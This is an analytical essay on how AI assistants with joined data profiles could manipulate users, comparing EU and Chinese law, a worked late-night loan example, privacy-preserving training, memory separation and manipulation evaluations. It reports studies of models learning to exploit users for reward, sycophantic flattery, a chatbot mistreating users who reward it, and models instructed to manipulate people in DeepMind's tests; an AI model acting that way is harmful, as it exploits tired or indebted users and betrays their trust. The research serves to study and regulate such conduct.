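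Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans several uses of AI. The first two bans concern manipulation and have applied since February 2, 2025. The Commission adopted guidelines on them two days later, but the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the guidelines are not binding, so courts may read the law differently.

Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. To enforce either ban, a regulator has to prove all of its elements:

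| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behavior | Material distortion that appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision and changes the decision | Material distortion |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

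Subliminal techniques, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to notice, work below conscious awareness. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines describe manipulative techniques as those that exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or situations that make people easier to influence. Situations matter most for a cross-domain profile, because payments and orders reveal when someone is broke or up late. Unlike Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, the ban doesn't require the technique to be hidden, so it also protects people who notice a technique but can't resist it.

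Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's ban on manipulation requires an intention to harm. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the guidelines as covering a system that manipulates people even if no one at the company intended harm, unless the effect is incidental and the company took suitable precautions. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads them as requiring intent. The Act's wording favors the first reading, since it covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behavior. That reading would also cover a recommender that learned to exploit people because doing so raised its reward.

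The guidelines illustrate Article 5(1)(b) with an algorithm that aims ads for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes. Freshfields, a law firm, adds the example of insurance pricing that exploits poorer customers' situations to charge them more. The article covers only the vulnerabilities it lists, but the guidelines interpret "economic situation" fairly broadly, so temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count. Loneliness does not count because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it could still violate Article 5(1)(a).

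"Material distortion" means a substantial effect on behavior. The idea comes from EU consumer law, where the test is whether a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average consumer is a poor standard when a system tailors its message to one person.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as severity, duration, reversibility and the person's vulnerability. Under the guidelines, a music service may detect a listener's mood and pick songs to match, as long as it doesn't play too much depressing music. Because the ban requires proof of significant harm, it is much narrower than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation.

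National authorities enforce both bans. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

### Deceptive design and feeds without profiling

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and it does not require proof of harm. But it excludes practices that EU consumer law or the GDPR already covers, including many of the tricks that shops use. It also applies only to services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it probably doesn't cover a lender's own app or an assistant that answers its user privately.

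Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. A feed could show the newest posts first, for example. They can still make the profiled version the default. The Act also bans platforms from using profiles to target ads at children, or at anyone on the basis of sensitive data such as health or religion.

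The Commission has begun to enforce these rules. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because the site's blue checkmarks misled people about which accounts it had verified. That design was the same for everyone, so the decision doesn't show how a regulator would prove that a company had exploited one person's profile. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalized recommender. The Commission's October study of online advertising found that the Act had not yet made it clearer how well large platforms prevent their ad systems from harming people.

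### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed a much broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11 (European Commission, *Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after the law enters into force.

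The Digital Fairness Act would ban deceptive and manipulative design by every business that deals with consumers online, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Ten practices would be illegal in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeatedly asking people to reverse a decision, and the Commission could add more. The Commission could also fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

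The proposal also changes the definition of a vulnerable consumer. Current law mentions infirmity, age and credulity, and the new text adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable. But the threshold is high. People who are tired and worried about the rent may not meet it, because most of them can still make decisions, even if they make worse ones than usual.

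The rules on profiling are narrower. They would extend the existing limits on ads that target children or use sensitive data to businesses that are not platforms. They would also ban harmful personalized prices if the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a child or vulnerable. The Commission's impact assessment had favored a general ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on advertising does not include one.

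Companies would not be required to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy but makes the pricing rule easy to avoid, because a system that sets prices from a user embedding can charge desperate customers more without anyone at the company knowing they are desperate.

### China's rules on recommendations and automated decisions

China's rules on recommendation algorithms have been in force since March 2022. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Han Kun Law Offices, 2026) summarizes the main duties. A service must let users turn off personalized recommendations and must explain the basic logic behind them. It must not use people's preferences or buying habits to set unreasonably different prices.

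Article 8 also bans algorithms that induce users to become addicted or spend too much. Unlike the AI Act, it does not require proof that the algorithm impaired anyone's judgment or did significant harm. However, the rules don't define how much spending is too much. Article 17 lets users choose or delete the tags that a service has attached to them. This works for a tag such as "likes hiking", but a user embedding has no readable tags to delete.

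Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions in general to be transparent and fair, and bans unreasonable differences in prices and other terms. A company that uses automated decisions for marketing must offer an option that ignores personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. If an automated decision significantly affects someone's rights, they can demand an explanation and reject a decision made by software alone.

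Serious violations of the privacy law can cost a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its annual revenue, while fines under the recommendation rules are capped at 100,000 yuan. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and three other agencies began a nearly three-month campaign against addictive recommendations, price discrimination and other misuse of algorithms. Campaigns like this can change many apps quickly, but they produce few reasoned decisions that clarify what counts as excessive spending.

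### China's rules on human-like AI

China's newest rules, in force since July 15, 2026, apply to AI services that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that much would depend on whether it covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version is closer to covering only companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists work assistants, customer service and question answering among the services the rules exclude, as long as they involve no ongoing emotional interaction. An assistant like Qwen is probably exempt when it orders food, but its status is less clear if people also regularly confide in it.

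According to Latham & Watkins, the rules forbid services from pushing users into unreasonable decisions against their interests, by manipulating their emotions or by other means. They also ban flattering users so much that they become dependent. The second ban is closer to the sycophancy found in assistants with memory. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quotes a law school dean who expects companies to stop aiming for maximum engagement.

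Under the full text, as translated by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa (2026), a company generally needs a user's consent to share their conversations with a third party, and it needs separate consent to train models on sensitive information from those conversations. The company must also assess its service's safety before launch and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers training data, emergencies, time spent and complaints, but no item specifically concerns what users buy or borrow.

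Fines are at most 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if a violation harms someone's life or health. These amounts are negligible for a company as large as Alibaba. The authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service, which is a much greater threat.

### A late-night loan under both systems

Suppose a woman has €40 in her account four days before payday and has ordered dinner after 11 p.m. on three nights this week. The assistant in her payment app infers that she is short of money and tired. At 11:40 p.m. it offers to lend her €300 for a month at a fee of €25, and she accepts.

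In the EU, a regulator would first have to show that the timing changed her decision. Suppose the lender tested the offer on similar customers, and 120 of 1,000 accepted it late at night, compared with 80 of another 1,000 at noon. If everyone who would accept at noon would also accept at night, the late hour explains 40 of the 120 loans, or a third. Any one of the 120 borrowers would therefore probably have accepted at noon too, so the woman could hardly prove her own case. A regulator would find it easier, because the AI Act also covers distorting the behavior of a group.

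But the 40 extra loans could reflect convenience rather than impaired judgment. EU borrowers can usually withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days, so the lender's withdrawal records should help distinguish the two. If 30 of the 120 night borrowers withdrew and only 4 of the 80 noon borrowers did, convenience would be hard to accept as the explanation for that difference.

Significant harm would be the hardest element to prove. A €25 fee is small, and it may have saved her a larger overdraft charge. Across a million offers, the night timing would bring in an extra €1 million in fees, and the guidelines consider scale. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the effect on individuals must also be significant. The case would be stronger if the app repeated the offer every month and she kept accepting, because a year of fees would equal the original loan.

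Being short of money until payday may also be too common to count as a "specific" economic situation under Article 5(1)(b), which does not list tiredness. A newer EU law on consumer credit, which has applied since November 20, 2026, requires lenders to tell people when they have used automated processing of their data to personalize an offer. The woman would learn that the offer was personalized, but not necessarily that the app had judged her to be tired.

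In China, the first problem would be finding a rule that fits:

| Rule | Does it cover the offer? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Possibly | Impaired judgment and significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Possibly | Whether her situation is on the list, and significant harm |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Probably not | A private assistant is probably not a platform |
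| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Possibly | Whether timing an offer counts as manipulative design |
| China's recommendation rules, Article 8 | Possibly | Whether one loan counts as excessive spending |
| China's privacy law, Article 24 | Yes | The company complies if she can easily refuse such marketing |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Probably not | Ongoing emotional interaction |

China's ban on unreasonable price differences would fit the case well if the app had raised her fee because she seemed desperate, but it does not fit an app that charges everyone the same fee and approaches each customer when they are most vulnerable.

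If the assistant were also the user's companion, China's rules on human-like AI would apply, and a regulator would not have to prove that the harm was significant. But it would have to show that the user's decision was unreasonable, whereas the test under the AI Act is whether the user was able to make an informed decision. These tests can give different results, because someone who is half asleep can still take a sensible loan, and someone who has thought carefully can take a terrible one. The Chinese rules also require services that involve finance to follow the financial regulators' rules, which may be a more direct way to stop the loan offer.

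### Whether off switches work

An option to turn off profiling avoids these problems of proof, because nobody has to show that the personalization was manipulative. But people have to find the option, use it and keep profiling off. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but these feeds were hard to find, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when users reopened them. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to save the user's choice. Meta said it would appeal.

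Neither the Digital Services Act nor the Chinese rules require companies to publish how many people turn personalization off, so good evidence on this is scarce. In one experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram than people who kept the usual feed. They also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change.

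An experiment on X suggests that turning an algorithm off may not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved toward more conservative positions on some issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch.

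In both experiments, the researchers chose which feed people saw. People who turn personalization off themselves may be more determined to change their habits, or already less influenced by the feed. Many might also switch personalization back on to save effort, since customers in Alibaba's homepage experiment had to search more without it.

The woman with the loan would have needed to use the switch before that night, when she had no particular reason to think about it. Even if she had, the app could still offer loans to all its customers at 11:40 without using profiles, and some of them would be tired and short of money.

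### Too narrow or too vague

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposed law leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies have designed and tested on them. The law would mostly require an off switch for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models. In the Commission's public consultation, 58% of those who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. People who answer consultations are not typical users, but the result weakens the claim that consumers want these features on by default.

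Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of what happened with cookie banners, when companies made the choices tedious and people's annoyance then became an argument for weakening the law. She also counts exhaustion and financial pressure among the things that make people vulnerable online, and both apply to the woman with the loan.

Other critics want the law to cover the profile as well as the offer. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, complains that the proposal leaves consumers unprotected from tracking and the data trade. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project in Amsterdam, had proposed that exploiting "digital vulnerability" should count as a breach of a company's professional duties. This would have made the loan case easier, because the regulator could have focused on what the company did with its knowledge. By contrast,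 BEUC (2026), in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, supports the proposal because it sets clearer limits.

Businesses worry more about uncertainty. Before the proposal appeared, the law firm Goodwin (2025) warned that EU digital law was becoming complex and burdensome, especially for smaller companies, and that its acts describe manipulation in different terms. The disagreement over intention in the AI Act supports this complaint, since two groups of specialists read the same guidelines in opposite ways. The Future of Privacy Forum, which is not arguing for weaker rules, also calls some of the Act's conditions highly subjective.

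The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find the definitions in the rules on human-like AI unclear and the criteria for vulnerable groups too simple. The rules single out children and the elderly, and Dong and Wang would also consider a person's mental state. This would protect more people, but companies would have to monitor users' moods to comply, and they could use the same information to time their offers.

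Listing banned practices is the best way to fix vague rules when violations are visible on the screen, as fake notifications are. An offer timed for a user's bad night looks the same as one sent at random, so a regulator could tell them apart only with access to the company's records and test results.

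## Safeguards built into the system

A regulator who needs a company's records to tell a well-timed offer from a randomly timed one will usually get them after the offer has gone out. Companies can build in safeguards beforehand by keeping each service's data separate, restricting what an assistant remembers, testing for manipulation, or preparing users to resist it. Each safeguard targets a different step in how a person's records can be used to manipulate them, so one can work as designed without blocking the other steps.

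### Training together without sharing records

Federated learning lets several services train a model together without sharing their records. In the basic version, each service trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the updated parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server averages these parameters and sends the result back for another round of training. *FedCGR* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to cross-domain recommendation by giving more weight to services whose customers behave similarly. The services don't share purchase histories, but Liu and colleagues don't claim differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from what the services do share.

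Samra, Sukhorukov and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Sequential Recommendation with Representation-Level User Transfer*, use a design in which services exchange user embeddings. They tested it on the music service Zvuk and the online shop MegaMarket, with about 96,000 users each, half of whom used both. Training repeats four steps:

1. The music service's model condenses a person's listening history into an embedding and sends it to the shop.
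2. The shop's model combines the embedding with the person's shopping history and predicts the next product.
3. The shop's model calculates how a different embedding would have improved the prediction, and sends this correction back.
4. The music service's model adjusts itself so that its next embeddings are more useful to the shop.

The shop and the music service never share their records of individual purchases and songs. Even so, the shop's top ten recommendations, drawn from a catalog of more than 450,000 products, included the customer's next product 10.6% of the time. With shopping data alone, the figure was 9.0%, so this is a relative increase of 18.5%.

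This protects privacy but can leave the power to steer people intact, because the joined model still exists. Let $X_1$ be the shop's records, $X_2$ the music service's records and $g(X_2)$ the embedding that crosses between them. In the earlier notation,

$$V_{X_1} \le V_{X_1,\,g(X_2)} \le V_{X_1,\,X_2}$$

Like a personality score, the embedding can't be more informative than the records used to compute it. But the fourth step trains $g$ to pass on whatever helps the shop's predictions most. If a food app and a lender trained a model this way, the lender would never learn what a customer ate, but it could still receive numbers that reflect her late orders in bad weeks and use them to call her during one. Moving the whole calculation onto her phone would hide the numbers from the lender too, but the phone could still show her the loan offer at eleven at night.

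Samra and colleagues also tested how much the embedding itself contributes, using a second dataset of articles and videos. They trained the joint model as usual, then changed what it received when making recommendations. These are the gains over a model trained on one service, on a score that rewards placing the right item near the top:

| Embedding supplied | Users of both services | Users of one service |
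|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 26.3% | None exists |
| A random one | 25.7% | 23.0% |
| None | 24.4% | 25.8% |

Removing the other service's information about a person reduced a 26-point gain by only about 2 points, and people with no record at the other service benefited almost as much. Samra and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from training the models together. If so, someone who refuses to have their data exchanged still faces a model improved by other people's joined data. But the comparison doesn't include a model that got the same extra training without the second service, so some of the gain may not come from joining data.

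The privacy protection is also incomplete. Samra and colleagues say their design has no specific defense against someone who tries to reconstruct a person's history from the embeddings.

Services can limit what they share with each other. In *FedCRF* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), services exchange only numerical summaries of product descriptions and never link a customer across services. The method still raised the share of customers' held-out purchases that appeared among ten recommendations by 4% to 10% in four Amazon product categories. A simulated attacker who intercepted the summaries could hardly tell who had bought what. This approach prevents a cross-domain profile of a person from forming, but each service keeps its own profile and can use it to steer the customer.

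None of these designs changes what the model is trained to achieve. That requires either a different objective, such as Carroll and colleagues' proposed penalty for shifting people's preferences, or a rule about which decisions may use the model.

### Separating an assistant's memories

An assistant that puts every stored note into every conversation can let a note about school distort an answer about health. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tried sorting the notes under headings such as health, finance and employment, and adding new headings where needed. They used the same deliberately difficult test as Pulipaka and colleagues, who had tried stricter filters. The table shows average failure rates before and after each change:

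| Safeguard | Irrelevant memory distorts the answer | Assistant fails to use a relevant memory | Memory causes flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings (Hannoon) | 56% → 47% | 23% → 21% | 97% → about 95% |
| Second model picks the notes (Pulipaka) | 50% → 31% | 19% → 27% | Nearly unchanged |
| Only notes worded much like the request (Pulipaka) | 50% → 0% | 20% → 97% | 88% → 14% |

Headings do not make the assistant less useful, but they only guide the model, which can still read every note. The strictest filter worked by withholding almost all of the notes from the assistant.

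The choice of model mattered more than the headings. With the notes in a plain list, irrelevant memories distorted Claude Opus 4.5's answers in 18% of cases, and the model missed relevant ones in only 2%. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 had rates of 91% and 12%. A model can therefore keep within these boundaries fairly well and still be useful, so developers have little excuse for shipping one that doesn't.

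### Blocking the use of health or money troubles

A company could also forbid its assistant to use signs of illness or financial distress. Deleting every note on those subjects would not be enough, as *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows with 288 fictional histories. In each, several conversations together reveal a sensitive fact that no single conversation reveals. In one history, a conversation explains that a code name stands for a repayment schedule for overdue rent, and others connect the user's next payment to that name. No note says that the user is behind on rent. Later the user asks for a short message about changing a payment date, which doesn't need to mention the debt.

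Yang and colleagues tested six memory systems with a small Qwen model instructed not to volunteer private facts. The model's answers stated the full sensitive connection in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, compared with 22.9% when it had the complete conversations. The system with the lowest rate had fewer disclosures mainly because it lost information. It gave the model all the necessary facts only 60% of the time, and when it did, the model disclosed the connection about as often as it did with the worst system.

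An assistant can also act on such an inference without stating it, which matters more for steering users. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) addresses this influence by testing whether an observer can tell from a routine answer that a particular irrelevant memory was in the prompt. *InferPriv* (2026) examines whether the messages an assistant writes for its user let recipients guess sensitive facts.

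The same approach would work for offers. Testers could ask a sample of consenting customers whether they are in debt, then try to guess their answers from only the timing and terms of the offers they received. If the guesses are much better than chance, the system is using debt or a proxy for it. This would catch a system that has learned from a harmless-looking proxy, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did from users' favorite colors, even if the word "debt" never appears in its data. The test wouldn't by itself show harm, because an offer of free debt advice would also reveal who is in debt.

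### Visible profiles and expiry dates

If people could see and edit their profiles, they could correct mistakes and remove facts they don't want used. Studies of ChatGPT's memory cited in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) found that users don't fully know what it stores, so they may need this help. But people can't edit a user embedding, so a company could show them a list of notes while using the embedding to choose their offers. Showing the reason for an offer next to it would be more useful to someone deciding whether to accept.

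Expiry dates on stored data are easy to enforce but protect users less than they seem to. Deleting wine orders after a year would help someone who has stopped drinking. But a one-year limit would hardly weaken Alipay's predictions, since Dou and colleagues found that payment histories longer than about 60 days added little. Wayfair's furniture recommendations depend more on older browsing. The facts most useful for exploiting someone, such as today's balance and last night's orders, are also the newest, so no practical expiry date removes them in time. Limiting the purposes for which data can be used would protect users even while the data is new. For example, the payment app could be allowed to use a low balance to warn of an overdraft fee but not to decide when to advertise credit.

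### Measuring manipulation with real people

Google DeepMind's tests are the most detailed published by any laboratory. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100. Some then talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and the rest read information cards that favored one side. Afterward everyone rated their view again and decided whether to make a commitment in principle and one involving money.

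The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. The researchers also instructed it to use specific manipulative techniques in one condition and not to deceive anyone in the other. They separately measured how often the model used manipulative techniques (propensity) and how much people's views and actions changed (efficacy). The model could change both views and actions, but using the techniques more often didn't consistently make it more successful. Results also differed by subject and country.

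A developer who only counts manipulative phrases could therefore miss a persuasive model, or worry about one that nobody believes. But the efficacy score is also flawed because, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge, it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons.

The British government's AI Security Institute measures influence in a similar way and took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials. Those trials did vary personal data, but only a participant's stated view and a few other facts.

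Tests without human participants are cheaper and less reliable. *CogManip* (2026) scores models on 15 manipulative strategies across 1,000 scenarios. More capable models tended to score worse, with GPT-5.4 a notable exception. This ranking may not hold for other tasks, since *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) finds that rankings don't carry over between them. Tests on simulated targets can also mislead. In a test designed by OpenAI, GPT-4o persuaded another AI to hand over money up to 57% of the time. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a version with human participants, in which 32.4% of those without special preparation agreed to pay, knowing the money was not real.

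### What counts as too manipulative

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The definition sets no numerical cutoff for how large the change must be, and Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory.

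The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before a new frontier model's first public release, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. An "alert threshold" set below the danger level is meant to give early warning. Before releasing a model that reaches the danger level, the company must make a documented case that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. It also monitors models for problems after release. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says that the process still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

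The framework is a poor fit for a super app for two reasons. First, it treats manipulation as misuse by "threat actors", a term that doesn't fit well with a company selling loans through its own assistant. Second, it calls for a new assessment when a later version of a model becomes materially more capable. Connecting an unchanged model to a customer's payments may not trigger one, even though it would give the assistant new abilities.

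Other frameworks don't fill this gap. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, saying it would handle persuasion through other policies. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers harmful manipulation, but Akbulut and colleagues note that it defines manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes, which are hard to measure before release.

The published tests also leave out the conditions most relevant to long-term behavioral profiles. Google DeepMind's participants had one conversation with a model that did not have months of their records. Velez and colleagues' trial lasted eight weeks but had no comparison group without the accumulated history.

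Adding a profile to such tests would require many more people. Suppose 12% of customers accept an offer based on one service's records and 13% accept one based on a joined profile. Detecting that difference reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level) takes about 17,000 people in each group, while Google DeepMind's nine studies averaged about 1,100 people each. A payment app with five million customers could do it with fewer than 1% of them. Companies like this are best able to run the missing experiment, but they would be testing their own systems.

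### Teaching people how the model works

Fan and colleagues tested whether LLMimic, a tutorial that takes about 15 minutes, makes people harder to persuade. The user plays the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, copy example answers, then pick whichever of two answers a reward system prefers, and see how this training can produce biased or emotionally persuasive text.

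Of the 274 American adults in the final sample, 141 did the tutorial and 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Each then interacted with a GPT-4o agent that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no good reason, or recommended hotels while promoting some as "Featured". The agents adapted their messages to each person's demographic details.

The tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, margin of error 0.35 to 0.96). If half of untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of trained people would be, though the figure could plausibly be from 26% to 49%.

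All payments were imaginary. The persuasion came right after the tutorial, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts a week. The tutorial lowered success rates for the charity as well as the scam, so some of the effect may be general reluctance. People who had done the tutorial rated the hotel agent as more truthful and spent longer with it, which hints at better judgment. But higher AI literacy scores didn't explain the drop in persuasion, so it's unclear what people had learned that protected them.

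Labels have a weaker record. Fan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which telling people that a message was AI-generated, or might be biased, did not reliably reduce its influence. This is understandable, because readers cannot infer a message's purpose from the label "written by AI". In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, "Sponsored" labels, which disclose a commercial purpose, and a warning lowered the odds of choosing a sponsored book by about a fifth (odds ratio about 0.79). The tutorial had a larger estimated effect, but its margin of error includes 0.79, and the two experiments used different tasks.

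Both approaches depend on the person noticing an attempt to persuade. They could help someone question a chatbot's praise for a hotel, but they would do much less for someone who gets an ordinary, accurate loan offer on the one night of the month when she is likely to accept it.

### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would put the burden on the company instead. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies holding sensitive data about people should be "information fiduciaries", with obligations like those of a doctor or lawyer. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Their proposed duty would bar companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Applied to an assistant, the duty would break the last two links. The company could keep the joined profile and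 use it to find the woman a better dinner, but not to find a more profitable one that she would merely tolerate.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen made the main objection to imposing a duty of loyalty to users. Directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and a company funded by advertising profits from the practices the new duty would forbid. The objection is weaker for an assistant that people pay for, and a clear law would override shareholders' wishes as other consumer laws do. But a vague duty to serve users' "best interests" would let a company with conflicting interests decide what those are. It could also become paternalistic, because people are entitled to make choices that may be bad for them, such as borrowing money or eating an unhealthy dinner.

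A narrower duty would be easier to audit: the operator's earnings must not affect the recommendation. In the earlier restaurant example, the first meal was worth 30 yuan to the user and 2 to the operator, and the second was worth 27 and 8. If the assistant gives the operator's earnings a weight of $w$, it prefers the second meal when

$$27 + 8w > 30 + 2w$$

which means when $w$ is above 0.5. An auditor with a test copy of the assistant could raise the second meal's commission to 32 yuan and repeat the request. The recommendation would then change at any weight above 0.1. A loyal assistant would recommend the first meal both times.

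An assistant could pass this test and still be disloyal. If its training rewarded profitable sales, it may have learned to favor certain restaurants without looking at the commission, so the auditor would also need to see what the training rewarded. An average over all customers could hide harm to a small group, since Williams and colleagues' chatbot mistreated only the 2% of users who would reward it for doing so.

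For loans, the auditor could use the comparison of cancellations and missed payments described earlier. If borrowers the system approached at night did worse than similar borrowers approached at random hours, the company would have to explain why its timing is in their interest.
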